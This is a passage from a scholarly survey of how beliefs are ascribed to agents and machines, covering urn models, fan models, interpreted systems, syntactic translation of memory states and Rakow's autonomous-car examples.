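In his own reply, Dennett gives up premise 2 for real agents. He says we start from perfect rationality and revise downwards "as circumstances dictate", until the agent is just rational enough to reach the conclusions relevant to what it is doing. Jago asks how we should measure rationality and how much of it to remove. Without an answer, an ascriber would delete whichever beliefs had led to false predictions, so the procedure could explain any exam result afterwards but could not predict it.

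Jaakko Hintikka's 1975 work offers one possible measure. He suggested that people of limited logical ability treat some impossible worlds as possible because they do not notice the contradictions in them. He described such worlds using Veikko Rantala's urn models, which Jago (2006) explains through a game in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*. Two players evaluate a sentence by drawing individuals from an urn. The falsifier draws for each "everyone", the verifier draws for each "someone", and the sentence is true if the verifier has a winning strategy. The urn's contents stay the same in an ordinary model, but in a changing model individuals may disappear between draws and come back later.

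The depth d of a sentence is the largest number of quantifiers ("everyone" or "someone") nested inside one another. Suppose the urn contains two people, Ann and Bob. Ann knows herself and Bob, and Bob knows only himself. "Someone knows everyone" has depth 2, and it is true because Ann does. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" has depth 3, and it is false. The falsifier draws Bob, the verifier has to draw Bob again because Bob knows only himself, and the falsifier then draws Ann, whom Bob does not know.

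Now suppose that Ann disappears after the second draw. The falsifier's last draw has to be Bob, whom both of them know, so the depth-3 sentence becomes true. This model makes three sentences true together: there is more than one person, someone knows only himself, and everyone knows someone who knows everyone. They contradict one another, but it takes three draws to expose the contradiction. (Jago's version of the example removes Bob instead of Ann, but the depth-3 sentence then stays false, because Bob knows nobody who knows Ann.)

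A model is d-invariant if the urn's contents stay the same for the first d draws. Such a model agrees with an ordinary model about every sentence of depth d or less. Hintikka treats d as a measure of logical competence. An agent with competence 2 cannot distinguish the model with the disappearing Ann from a possible world. To revise downwards, an ascriber would find the value of d that best predicts the agent's behaviour, and treat all the suitable d-invariant models, as well as the ordinary ones, as compatible with the agent's beliefs.

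Jago has two objections. The first is that urn models make no difference to sentences without quantifiers, because evaluating them involves no draws. Whatever the value of d, the agent still believes every truth of propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The student would therefore get full marks on that part of the exam. The same applies to Konolige's two chess programs. Chess is finite, so one could in principle write out its rules without quantifiers, and S2 would again know whether White has a forced win.

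The other objection is that one number cannot measure a person's competence in every subject. Suppose a mathematician spends months proving a theorem of depth n. An unrelated theorem of depth n − 1 also follows from what she knows, but she has never thought about it. If her competence is at least n, the model implies that she knows the unrelated theorem. If it is lower, the number understates her ability, because she has just proved a theorem of depth n.

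Another way to revise downwards uses the length of justifications. An ascriber could arrange the ideal agent's beliefs in a network that shows which beliefs support which. Beliefs that come directly from experience need no support from others. The complexity of any other belief is the length of the shortest path back to beliefs that support it. The ascriber then removes the most complex beliefs first. As with urn models, a single cut-off does not suit the mathematician, who reasons much further in her own field than elsewhere.

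The network also has its own problem, because a set of beliefs does not show how the agent arrived at them. Suppose we need to ascribe three beliefs to explain what a maintenance robot does: the power is off, the screen is dark, and if the power is off, the screen is dark. The robot may have started with the first and third and inferred the second in one step, by modus ponens. Or it may have observed the first two and inferred the third, which takes two steps in a system that first derives "the power is not off or the screen is dark" and then rewrites it with "if". Because these histories require different amounts of reasoning, the ascriber cannot tell how rational the robot has to be. Choosing the shortest path does not help without knowing which beliefs came from experience.

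### Jago's fan models

Jago reverses the direction. Instead of removing beliefs from an ideal agent, the ascriber starts with a few and adds more:

1. Add the sentences that the agent's actions and expressed opinions indicate it accepts.
2. Add the everyday truths for which its experience is direct evidence, and ascribe suitable desires.
3. Add sentences that the agent could infer from these with its limited ability to reason.

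If Jago returns to a car park and sees an empty bay, his belief that the car is not there belongs to the second stage. His belief that someone has stolen it belongs to the third, because he has to infer it from the empty bay, his memory of parking there and the fact that cars do not usually move by themselves. The first two stages assume that the agent can correctly classify what it perceives, but not that it can draw inferences.

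The formal version is a tree. Its root carries the set B₀ of beliefs from the first two stages. Each branch leads to a new state that has all the sentences of the previous state plus one more, which the agent can infer from them by applying one of its rules once. If V(s) is the set of sentences at state s, and the tree leads from s to u by an inference to φ, then:

V(u) = V(s) ∪ {φ}

The ascriber looks for the smallest set of sentences that would explain the agent's behaviour, and finds the state nearest the root that contains them all. The number of steps from the root to that state is δ, which measures how rational the agent has to be. The agent then believes whatever appears in at least one state δ steps from the root:

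Bel φ = ◇…◇φ, with δ diamonds

Here ◇φ means that φ holds in at least one state reachable in one step. Jago calls the result a fan model because cutting off every branch at the same length leaves a fan shape.

Suppose B₀ contains "the power is off", "if the power is off, the screen is dark" and "if the screen is dark, nobody can read the warning", and the agent's only rule is modus ponens. If the agent calls a technician, and the belief that the screen is dark is enough to explain the call, then δ = 1, because deriving that belief takes one step. The ascriber need not ascribe the belief that nobody can read the warning, which would take a second step.

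This implies that an agent can believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. Jago accepts that this sounds odd, and compares it to a row of colour patches that runs gradually from red to orange. Any sharp boundary between red and orange would be artificial, but the patches at the two ends clearly differ. Similarly, one step of inference changes a set of beliefs only slightly, but many steps can change it a lot.

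The value of δ depends on which rules the tree uses. In a longer draft of the same paper, Jago notes that if any valid argument counted as a single rule, one step would reach every consequence, and the agent would again count as omniscient. The choice of rules can also reflect how hard different inferences are. Many people find modus tollens (inferring "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q") harder than modus ponens. In a standard system whose only basic rule is modus ponens, deriving the principle behind modus tollens takes seven steps. For a program, the ascriber can use the rules that the program applies.

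The objection about the mathematician applies to a fixed δ, since people do not reason equally far about everything. To address this, Jago gives each pair of sentences a degree of relevance and excludes branches that stray too far from the subject. In his example, someone takes off her high heels after checking the weather. An ascriber can explain this without considering a line of thought from icy pavements to whether murder is wrong. However, the ascriber has to decide what counts as relevant, as well as how large δ should be.

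These choices affect how much the model predicts. If the ascriber picks δ to fit one exam script, the model will naturally fit that script, so the ascriber can test it only by keeping δ and the rules the same for the next exam. The definition also counts as beliefs whatever an agent could infer, whether or not it has done so. If the agent has time for one inference and could draw either of two conclusions, the model ascribes belief in both. Fan models avoid the implausible predictions that come with omniscience, but they still assume that agents use their reasoning ability more or less rationally.

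### Every system has an interpretation

Jago assumes that an agent's behaviour usefully limits which beliefs we can ascribe to it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, study how strict these limits are when an ascriber knows all of a system's behaviour and nothing about its insides. The system receives inputs and produces outputs in discrete steps, possibly with some randomness. Its policy gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs.

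To ascribe beliefs and a goal to a system, the ascriber describes an imaginary environment, which McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. It responds to the system's actions with inputs, and at each step it produces a signal of success or no success that the system cannot observe. The goal is to succeed at least once. If no policy is more likely to achieve this than the system's own, the system behaves like an ideally rational agent that has this goal and believes it is in this environment. The ascription is then permissible, even if the system's real surroundings are completely different.

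McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For instance, if success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. They also show that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic. Any deterministic policy is the only optimal one in an environment where the smallest departure from it makes success permanently impossible. A random policy cannot be the only optimal one, because the deterministic policies it mixes would each do equally well.

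These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to distinguish agents from other things by checking whether a thing's behaviour makes sense in terms of beliefs and goals. Even a stone's behaviour makes sense if we assume the stone believes that it can achieve its goals only by lying still.

The framework also allows two different accounts of how beliefs change. Suppose that in its first step a system either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. It cannot tell which has happened. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The system should choose B, because if it is in X it has already achieved its goal. Two permissible interpretations both predict this choice. On the first, the system now believes that it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. McGregor and colleagues call this kind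 of updating value-laden filtering, because it assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. On the second, the system updates by ordinary Bayesian reasoning and believes that it is probably in X, but only the first success counts toward its goal.

The results about updating do not extend to every kind of limited agent. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver wants to take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. He leaves too early if he always turns off and misses the exit if he never does. Turning off at each exit with probability ½ gives him a ¼ chance of success, the best he can do without memory. McGregor and colleagues show that, in a version of this problem, no permissible interpretation of the optimal policy updates by value-laden filtering.

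The framework also does not solve the logic student's problem. It does not distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the number of biscuits squared is 49, because the two are true in the same circumstances. A person can believe the first without having worked out the second. McGregor and colleagues say that they ascribe behaviour consistent with a belief and do not claim that the agent reasons about it.

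### Whether the ascriptions are facts about the agent

If every system has some interpretation, we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it has one. Dennett can accept this, because he requires more of an ascription than consistency with behaviour. He calls belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", but says that people can detect it only by adopting the predictive strategy and confirm it only by that strategy's success. We can't predict what a stone will do by claiming that it believes it must lie still or fail, because we have to know what the stone will do before we can work out what to ascribe to it. But someone who ascribed beliefs to the vacuum cleaner could predict that it would go to the hall without ever having seen it go there. McGregor and colleagues agree that their framework leaves out a crucial part of Dennett's idea, which is that the intentional stance is much more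 productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that bounded rationality may help to explain the difference.

An example from McCarthy counts against the objection that the stance's usefulness reflects our ignorance and tells us little about the agent. He imagines robots living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. The robots know this rule, which is the whole physics of their world, and how the grid began. But they cannot simulate their world as fast as it runs, so they can never calculate what another robot is about to do. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others. If so, an agent could know all the physical laws and still need such ascriptions. The ascriptions would work because of patterns in the other robots' behaviour, and those patterns would exist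 whatever the predictor's interests.

Predictive success still might not determine a single set of beliefs. McCarthy compares ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, which almost never has two different solutions unless the message is very short. He expects the same of beliefs, at least for systems of practical interest. Where several predicates B are reasonably good, he counts the machine as believing only what all of them ascribe to it. His preference for economy would exclude many of the interpretations that McGregor and colleagues permit, including the stone's. It is less clear how that preference applies to the system that may be in X or Y, because the two interpretations predict the same actions and neither is obviously simpler. Under McCarthy's rule, the system would have no belief about which environment is more likely, and Quine might say that there is no fact to discover. A programmer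 could look in the system's memory for a stored probability of 0.9, but would then need a reason to count that number as one of the system's beliefs.

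## Reading beliefs off the agent's internal state

Someone who can inspect an agent's memory does not have to infer its beliefs from its behavior, but still has to decide which memory contents amount to which beliefs. Alechina and Logan (2010, CEUR Workshop Proceedings, vol. 627) settle this in advance with a fixed translation from memory contents into sentences about the world. Their method is a form of syntactic belief ascription, which treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences attached to its state rather than as a set of possible worlds. The main alternative, the interpreted system, also starts from the agent's internal state, but credits the agent with believing everything that this state guarantees about the rest of the system.

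### A thermometer and a fixed translation

The method applies to a system of n agents and an environment. A global state of the system is a list

s = (s₁, …, sₙ, e)

in which sᵢ is the local state of agent i and e is the state of the environment. The environment's state makes each simple sentence in some chosen set, such as "it is warm outside", either true or false. An agent's local state consists of finitely many memory locations, each of which holds one of finitely many values.

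The translation, Aᵢ, assigns agent i a finite set of literals in each state. (A literal is a simple sentence or the negation of one.) Each literal corresponds to particular values in one or more memory locations. The truth definition for belief is then:

Bᵢp is true at s if and only if p ∈ Aᵢ(s).

In Alechina and Logan's example, an agent stores the output of its temperature sensor in a location lt as a whole number between −50 and 50. If lt = 20, the translation yields "the outside temperature is 20 °C", so that is what the agent believes. A coarser translation could turn all values above 20 into the single literal "it is warm", in which case an agent with lt = 23 would have the same belief as one with lt = 31.

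Suppose a robot has a second temperature sensor, with its own location lu. For both locations, the translation turns values above 20 into "warm" and values below 10 into "not warm", and ignores the values in between.

| lt | lu | Aᵢ(s) | What the robot believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | {warm} | It is warm |
| 25 | 4 | {warm, ¬warm} | It is warm, and it is not warm |
| 15 | 15 | { } | Nothing about whether it is warm |
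| no value | 24 | {warm} | It is warm |
| no value | no value | { } | Nothing about whether it is warm |

When the sensors disagree, the robot has contradictory beliefs. The method allows this, so principle D of KD45 (an agent never believes both a sentence and its negation) can fail. The contradiction does not spread to other subjects, because a literal can enter Aᵢ(s) only through the translation. When both sensors fail, the robot believes neither that it is warm nor that it is not.

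The translation does not depend on the actual weather. If the first sensor gets stuck at 25 and a blizzard begins, Aᵢ(s) still contains "warm", although the environment's state makes "warm" false. Both Bᵢ(warm) and ¬warm are then true at s, so the robot has a false belief.

Because the method refers to memory locations, it also covers agents that have no belief base, or list of stored sentences. For the wheeled robot described earlier, the translation could turn any value below 30 in location 7 into "there is an obstacle to the left". The claim that the robot turns right whenever it believes this then becomes a claim about what the program does when location 7 holds such a value. If an agent does have a belief base, the translation can copy it. A designer can ascribe goals in the same way, for instance by translating the value in a "target temperature" location into the goal of having the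 room at that temperature.

The epistemic logic textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), by Ronald Fagin and colleagues, had already described a model in which each state comes with an arbitrary set of formulas that the agent believes. Alechina and Logan say their proposal is technically equivalent, except that they show how to obtain the set from the values of the agent's variables. Critics complain that such sets have no interesting logic. Alechina and Logan intend this, because they think the logical properties of an agent's beliefs should come from its architecture and program.

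### The demand for grounding

Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agency computationally grounded if we can interpret it in terms of some concrete computational model. He argues that without such an interpretation we cannot claim that the theory expresses properties of real multi-agent systems. As it stands, KD45 is not grounded in this sense for a BDI agent, because the agent's code contains no accessibility relation.

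In *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, Wooldridge (1992) observes that people new to possible worlds tend to be uneasy about them and want to know whether the worlds exist, where they are, and how they map onto an agent's physical architecture. He says that without answers, one would be reluctant to treat the worlds as more than a theoretical nicety. Alechina and Logan quote a 2003 paper in which Wiebe van der Hoek and Wooldridge still found "usually no precise relationship" between accessibility relations and any concrete computational model. Alechina and Logan also point to a group of researchers who set out to verify agents designed according to a possible-worlds theory of belief, desire and intention, but in practice represented the agents' beliefs as a finite list of formulas.

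A fixed translation meets the demand directly, since we can check whether Bᵢp is true in a state by looking at the relevant memory locations. An account that keeps possible worlds can also meet it.

### Interpreted systems and situated automata

In an interpreted system, the worlds are states that the whole system passes through when it runs. An agent cannot distinguish two of them if its own local state is the same in both. Wooldridge's version of the definition has four parts:

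1. A run r assigns a global state r(u) to each moment u = 0, 1, 2, and so on. A run together with a moment, (r, u), is a point.
2. A system is a set of runs. An interpreted system is a system together with a record of which simple sentences are true at each point.
3. r(u) ∼ᵢ r′(u′) if and only if agent i has the same local state in r(u) and r′(u′).
4. Kᵢφ ("agent i knows φ") is true at (r, u) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, u′) of the system such that r(u) ∼ᵢ r′(u′).

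An agent knows a proposition exactly when its local state guarantees that the proposition is true. The relation ∼ᵢ is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so Kᵢ obeys the principles of S5, including T, the principle that whatever the agent knows is true.

Researchers in distributed systems developed this definition to make sense of the way they already talked. Joseph Halpern, whom Wooldridge quotes, gives the example of someone saying that one processor can't send a packet to another until it knows that the other received the previous packet. Stanley Rosenschein independently proposed an essentially equivalent definition for robots, as part of his theory of situated automata.

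Rosenschein (1985) writes in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* that artificial intelligence researchers usually took a machine to know a fact if it had stored a sentence expressing it, or could derive one from other stored sentences. Situated-automata theory instead analyses knowledge as a relation between the states of the machine and its environment over time. The theorist needs logic to describe this relation, but the machine does not have to contain any sentences.

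Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, preferred this view for an engineering reason. A robot that has to react quickly often does not have time to derive facts from a database of formulas and keep the database consistent with a changing world. Instead, the designer describes the environment and lists the conditions that the robot should track. A compiler called Ruler does the reasoning in advance and produces a circuit that updates its internal state in constant time at every clock cycle. If the description of the environment is correct, the method guarantees that the circuit's state will continue to correspond to the listed conditions. The information content of a state is what the machine's being in that state implies about the environment.

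They also define goals in terms of information, whereas Alechina and Logan need a separate translation for goals. If an agent has a single overall goal N, it also has the goal P when it has the information that P implies N. Suppose a robot's overall goal is a charged battery. When its state guarantees that it will have a charged battery if it reaches its dock, it also has the goal of reaching the dock.

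Alechina and Logan illustrate the definition of knowledge with an example from the "dining cryptographers" puzzle, in which some cryptographers want to find out whether one of them has paid for dinner without revealing who. Agent i has a variable v₁, and the sentence paidᵢ is true if and only if v₁ = Paid. Suppose v₁ = Paid in the agent's current local state. Every global state that the agent cannot distinguish from the current one contains the same local state, so v₁ = Paid and paidᵢ is true in all of them. Kᵢpaidᵢ is therefore true.

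Franco Raimondi used interpreted systems to verify multi-agent systems in his 2006 doctoral thesis. Alechina and Logan paraphrase three arguments from it for regarding them as already grounded:

- The definition refers to computational runs, so a description of a system's local states and protocols immediately provides a model in which to evaluate formulas.
- What an agent knows depends on whether local states are equal, which is a concrete computational matter.
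- A local state can be an array of variables, which allows a detailed description of the agent.

These arguments do show that interpreted systems are grounded in Wooldridge's sense, because the runs of the program determine whether each sentence about knowledge is true. Alechina and Logan object that the agent often does not have the knowledge ascribed to it in this way.

### Knowing what happens next

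Part of their objection concerns the work needed to evaluate Kᵢφ, which requires checking every global state that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one. Suppose the environment has ten features that can each be present or absent, and there is one other agent, with a thousand possible local states. Agent i may then have the same local state in up to 2¹⁰ × 1,000 global states, or about a million. For paidᵢ, the check is pointless because the modeller decided at the start that the value of v₁ determines the answer.

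The larger part concerns the extra knowledge that comes with Kᵢpaidᵢ. The agent is logically omniscient, so it also knows tautologies such as ¬(paidᵢ ∧ ¬paidᵢ). It knows infinitely many facts about its own knowledge, including KᵢKᵢKᵢKᵢpaidᵢ and KᵢKᵢKᵢKᵢ¬Kᵢ¬paidᵢ, even if its memory contains only v₁.

Alechina and Logan find a still stranger result when the language can refer to the future. Let ○q mean that q will be true in the next state. Suppose that a robot has a particular local state, "booting", only in the global state s₀. The only possible successor of s₀ is s₁, in which the doors of a lift on another floor are open. Let q be the sentence "the lift doors are open". Then:

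1. q is true at s₁.
2. ○q is true at s₀, because s₁ is the only successor of s₀.
3. The only global state s such that s ∼ᵢ s₀ is s₀ itself, because the robot is booting in no other.
4. ○q is therefore true at every global state that the robot cannot distinguish from s₀.
5. Kᵢ○q is true at s₀.

So the robot knows that the lift doors will be open, although it has no sensor for the lift and its program does not refer to the lift. The same argument applies to every other sentence that is true at s₁. Alechina and Logan conclude that this ascription of knowledge is not grounded, since an agent in an entirely deterministic system does not necessarily know what the next state will be.

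Suppose that a system has only one possible run, and that one of its agents is a clock that counts upwards without ever resetting. The clock's local state is different at each moment, so it can distinguish every point of the run from every other and therefore knows everything that is true, including the system's whole future. If the modeller adds a second run in which the lift is out of order, the clock can lose its knowledge of the lift even though the clock itself has not changed. An agent's knowledge in an interpreted system depends on which runs the modeller includes, as well as on the agent's program and memory.

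### Knowledge as information

Defenders of interpreted systems ascribe knowledge to an agent without supposing that it has thought about any of this. Halpern calls knowledge in this model "an external notion", and says that we need not picture a processor wondering whether it knows a fact. The programmer says, from outside, that the processor knows it. On this reading, the result about the lift is true and not very surprising. If the robot is booting, the lift doors will be open next, so anyone who understood the whole system could use the robot as a signal.

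Analysing a protocol requires this kind of knowledge. Suppose that processor 1 must never send a new packet before processor 2 has received the previous one, and that processor 1 sends whenever it is in local state a. Because its action depends only on its local state, it will break the rule if the system reaches a global state in which processor 1 is in a but the previous packet is still on its way. To be correct, the protocol must ensure that processor 2 has received the previous packet in every global state in which processor 1 is in a. This is also the condition for K₁(received) to be true when processor 1 is in a. The million states that were irrelevant to paidᵢ matter here because processor 1's memory alone does not determine what has happened to the packet.

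Secrecy is another case where sentence sets are a poor substitute. If there are three cryptographers and the second has paid, the first should find out that one of the other two paid, but not which:

K₁(paid₂ ∨ paid₃) ∧ ¬K₁paid₂ ∧ ¬K₁paid₃

If K₁paid₂ is false, the first cryptographer cannot work out from her local state that the second one paid, however well she reasons. The absence of "paid₂" from A₁(s) would not guarantee this, because her memory might contain the information in a form that the translation ignores. But the account of information can also exaggerate a danger, because under it the eavesdropper in the earlier encryption example "knows" the original message.

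Wooldridge grants that the analysis is useful for describing the information implicit in an agent's states, but he found it too coarse for the agents in his thesis and thought it unclear how the analysis related to them.

Kᵢ is correct about the booting robot if it describes information, but not if it is meant to describe what the robot will answer when asked or which facts its program can use in choosing a plan, because the program contains nothing about lifts. Kᵢ is also unsuitable as a general account of belief, because principle T rules out false beliefs. The syntactic method can describe what a program has available to act on, including its mistakes, but only with a suitable translation.

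### What makes a translation correct

Alechina and Logan say that we need a principled way of deciding what an agent believes, and they distinguish correct from incorrect ascriptions. But their definition works with any fixed translation. The location lt has 101 possible values, and for the single sentence "it is warm", a translation may assign each value the empty set, {warm}, {¬warm} or {warm, ¬warm}. That makes 4¹⁰¹ translations, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰. Under one of them, the robot believes that it is warm when lt is a prime number and has no view otherwise. This translation is precisely related to the program's states, so grounding does not rule it out.

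In practice, whoever builds the model chooses how to translate the agent's internal states into beliefs. If the builder is simply defining what "the robot believes that it is warm" will mean, the translation may be inconvenient but can't be false, so it isn't descriptive in the full sense. A descriptive translation has to be right or wrong by some standard other than the builder's own definition.

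The programmer's intentions are an obvious guide to translating an agent's internal state into beliefs, but they can differ from what the machine does. Rosenschein and Kaelbling note that when designers build a system out of symbolic expressions, the intended meanings are clear to them. Anyone who finds the sentence "the power is off" in a PRS agent's belief base will naturally translate it as the belief that the power is off. Now suppose a technician replaces a robot's Celsius sensor with a Fahrenheit one. When the temperature is 10 °C, lt = 50, and the old translation ascribes the belief that it is 50 °C outside. If the program still treats 50 as dangerous heat and closes all the shutters, it seems right to say that the robot has a false belief. If the technician has also updated the program to treat 50 as a cool day, the robot is not mistaken and the translation is out of date.

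A second candidate is the correlation between the agent's memory and its environment. Interpreted systems offer a strict version of this test, on which a translation is correct if the agent believes only what its state guarantees:

If p ∈ Aᵢ(s), then Kᵢp is true at s.

Rosenschein and Kaelbling's circuits would pass this test, since the compiler builds them to preserve such a correspondence. But the test excludes false beliefs. If the system includes even one state in which the sensor reads 25 during a blizzard, then lt = 25 does not guarantee that it is warm, so when lt = 25 the robot never believes that it is warm, even on a hot day with a working sensor.

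A weaker test requires the correlation to hold only when the equipment is in order:

If p ∈ Aᵢ(s) and the sensors are working as designed at s, then p is true at s.

The translation can now pass even though the robot has a false belief in the blizzard, but somebody has to specify what counts as working. The test also can't distinguish between sentences that are true in the same circumstances. When the sensor is working and lt = 25, "it is warm outside" is true, but so are "the sensor reads 25" and a sentence giving a certain voltage in the sensor's wire.

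Alechina and Logan touch on this problem in a footnote about the two sensors that disagree. They say the agent has contradictory beliefs only if its program uses beliefs about the outside world. If it uses beliefs about sensor readings, there is no contradiction, because "the first sensor reads 25" is compatible with "the second sensor reads 4". Whether the robot is consistent therefore depends on how the modeller translates its memory contents into beliefs. A modeller who verified that the robot never has contradictory beliefs might have shown only that the translation used beliefs about readings.

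The footnote suggests a third candidate, the program's use of the stored values. If a high value in either location makes the robot open a window, whatever is in the other location, that is a reason to translate the values into beliefs about the weather. If the robot instead compares the two locations and calls for a repair when they differ, it is treating the values as readings. These arguments assume that the robot's actions make some sense in the light of its beliefs, so they bring back part of the method of ascribing beliefs by assuming rationality. But the assumption has a smaller role here. The modeller uses it to choose a translation for known memory contents and must then keep to that translation, even in states where it makes the robot look foolish.

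### A car that is wrong about every other car

The tests can conflict. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow 2022) describes an autonomous car, ego, approaching another car in the opposite lane. Ego must avoid a collision and would like to turn left across the other car's path. If ego turns, a fast car will already have passed, but a slow one will collide with it. Ego cannot observe whether the car is fast or slow, but it can observe the car's colour, and it is convinced that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. This happens to be true in the example.

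Ego's colour sensor always swaps red and blue, so when a red, fast car approaches, ego believes that the car is blue and slow. Suppose ego's strategy is to turn when it believes that the other car is slow, and to drive straight on when it believes that the car is fast. It then turns exactly when turning is safe, and never has a collision.

Rakow concludes that this strategy makes no sense from ego's perspective, because ego's own simulation predicts a crash whenever it turns. She calls a system autonomous-decisive only if it chooses its actions based on the content of its beliefs and no strategy using the same observations would do better. Ego does as well as it could with perfect information about the other car, but it doesn't choose its actions based on the content of its beliefs. She would classify it as an automatic system that carries out decisions made at design time.

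One could instead argue that the memory state has been translated into the wrong belief. Rakow describes the state as the belief that the other car is slow, but it occurs only when the car is fast, and it leads ego to act appropriately for a fast car. If we judge the state by what it correlates with and the action it leads to, it should count as the belief that the car is fast. Ego's beliefs about the speed of other cars would then all be true, and its strategy would be sensible.

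Ego's simulation is the best reason for keeping the original translation. If the program uses the disputed state to simulate a car that advances one square at a time, and the simulated car then hits ego, the state functions in that part of the program as a representation of a slow car. This reason does not apply if ego has only a table that links colour readings to actions. A modeller who looked only at ego's driving could not tell the two programs apart.

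For a system that does not yet exist, the designer can choose the beliefs and the behaviour together. Rakow proves that a procedure can decide whether an autonomous-decisive system is possible, given a model of the environment, a list of goals, the available observations, the system's built-in knowledge and the set of beliefs it can represent. If such a system is possible, the procedure also constructs a suitable rule for forming beliefs. It finds a successful strategy, then assigns to each history of observations a belief that makes the strategy's next action look best. If ego's built-in knowledge allows it, such a rule could give ego the belief that the other car is fast when the sensor reports blue. The procedure selects beliefs because they justify successful actions, whether or not they are true.

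### Beliefs that several components put together

Rakow also warns that several components may jointly determine what an autonomous system believes, and that the system may have nothing to ensure that the result is rational. For example, a car's radar unit might register an obstacle ahead while its camera unit classifies the same patch of road as a metal drain cover. A third component, the planner, reads a summary of both and chooses the route. Alechina and Logan's method allows a literal to depend on several memory locations, but the modeller still has to decide which ones. Translating the two sensor units separately gives the car contradictory beliefs, whereas translating only the summary gives it one of them or neither.

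If each component's state guaranteed something about the environment, these guarantees would be easy to combine, because the car's whole state guarantees whatever any part of it guarantees. Interpreted systems have an operator for this, called distributed knowledge. The components have distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true at every point where each component has the same local state as it has at the current point. For example, if the radar's state guarantees that there is an object either ahead or to the left, and the camera's guarantees that there is nothing to the left, they have distributed knowledge that there is an object ahead, although neither knows it by itself. However, the planner may not have drawn this conclusion. Distributed knowledge also cannot represent the conflict over the drain cover, because two components cannot both know things that contradict each other.

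Real sensors usually provide only probabilities, which are harder to combine. Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out that a condition may be highly probable given the state of one component and highly improbable given the states of others. Suppose there is an obstacle on 90 of every 100 occasions when the radar produces a certain echo. On 8 of those 100 occasions the camera also detects a drain cover, and there is an obstacle on only 1 of those 8. The probability of an obstacle is 90% given the radar alone and 12.5% given both. A modeller who translated the echo as "there is an obstacle" would be right about the radar unit by itself, but would ascribe the wrong belief to a car that also uses the camera. Rosenschein and Michal Irani, a visiting student, responded by having designers state bounds on the probability of a condition given partial information about the agent's state. A prototype tool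 then derived circuits from these statements.

Rakow's cars avoid part of the difficulty because each has an explicit overall belief, which is a set of alternative realities. An alternative reality is a small model of the road, with a possible past, present and future. In one version of the example, ego considers two realities possible because it is unsure whether it started on the first square or the second. The designer decides in advance which beliefs ego can have. For example, ego might be able to represent fast and slow cars and roads of up to six squares.

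In Rakow's account, beliefs are sets of possible worlds, but they differ from the worlds of an interpreted system because ego constructs them and runs simulations on them. They need not include the actual world, so ego can be wrong. A modeller can read these worlds from ego's memory, much as one reads the sentences in a PRS agent's belief base. The choice between sentences and possible worlds is therefore separate from the choice between defining belief as what an agent has represented and defining it as what the agent's state guarantees.

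If the planner chooses all of the car's actions, there is a good case for translating the summary it reads and treating the radar and camera data as evidence. But the car may also have an emergency brake that responds directly to the radar. The car could then brake for an obstacle while its planner was plotting a route over a drain cover, and no single set of stored values would explain both actions. The formalism already allows for several agents, each with its own local state and translation, so the modeller can treat the brake and the planner as two agents and say that the brake believes there is an obstacle and the planner believes there is not.

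## Which consequences an agent believes, and when

With a fixed translation from memory to belief, a designer can list what an agent has stored at a given moment. Many agents also draw conclusions from what they store, so the designer has to decide which conclusions to ascribe to them as beliefs, and from what moment. The easiest choice is to assume closure, meaning that the agent's beliefs include everything that some stated rules of inference yield from them. The designer can then leave the agent's reasoning out of the model, treating it as always complete. This is harmless for some agents, but for others it ascribes beliefs they don't hold.

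### Two conditions for assuming closure

Alechina and Logan discuss agents that answer queries or choose actions on the basis of their beliefs. They argue that closure is a safe assumption about such an agent only under two conditions:

1. The rules in question are those of the agent's internal logic, that is, the inferences its program really makes. The agent can then derive every belief that the designer ascribes to it.
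2. The model divides time coarsely enough, and the agent reasons fast enough, for the agent to finish its inferences within one time step.

They allow an exception for very simple programs. If an agent only tests whether it believes p or ¬p, and the designer is right about those beliefs, the designer may as well ascribe all their classical consequences, because none of the program's choices depends on the extra beliefs. But the designer has to check that these consequences don't include a further belief that the program tests for. The robot whose two temperature sensors disagree has contradictory beliefs, which classically entail everything, including "there is an obstacle to the left". If the program tests for obstacles, the designer would wrongly predict that the robot is about to turn.

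### Three agents

The simplest agent only compares each query with a list of literals. Its internal logic has no rules, so closing its beliefs under that logic adds nothing to the list. Suppose the list contains "the power is off", and one of the agent's plans applies when it believes "the power is off or the fuse has blown". If the program looks for that whole sentence in the list, it will find no match and the plan will not run, although a designer who assumed closure under classical logic would expect it to.

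A forward-chaining agent looks for a rule whose conditions are all among its beliefs, adds the rule's conclusion, and repeats this until no rule yields a new belief. With finitely many facts and simple rules, it soon halts. Its beliefs are then closed, but only under the weak logic of if-then rules described earlier. If the agent believes that the screen is dark whenever the power is off, and learns that the screen is not dark, it does not conclude that the power is on, because it lacks modus tollens.

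Whether such an agent meets the condition about time depends on what the designer wants to know. Suppose the agent takes 200 milliseconds to work through a new observation, at one millisecond per inference. The designer can treat its beliefs as closed in a model with time steps of one second. But if the model is meant to show that a robot stops within 50 milliseconds of seeing a child, the same assumption would attribute to the robot conclusions that it would not reach in time.

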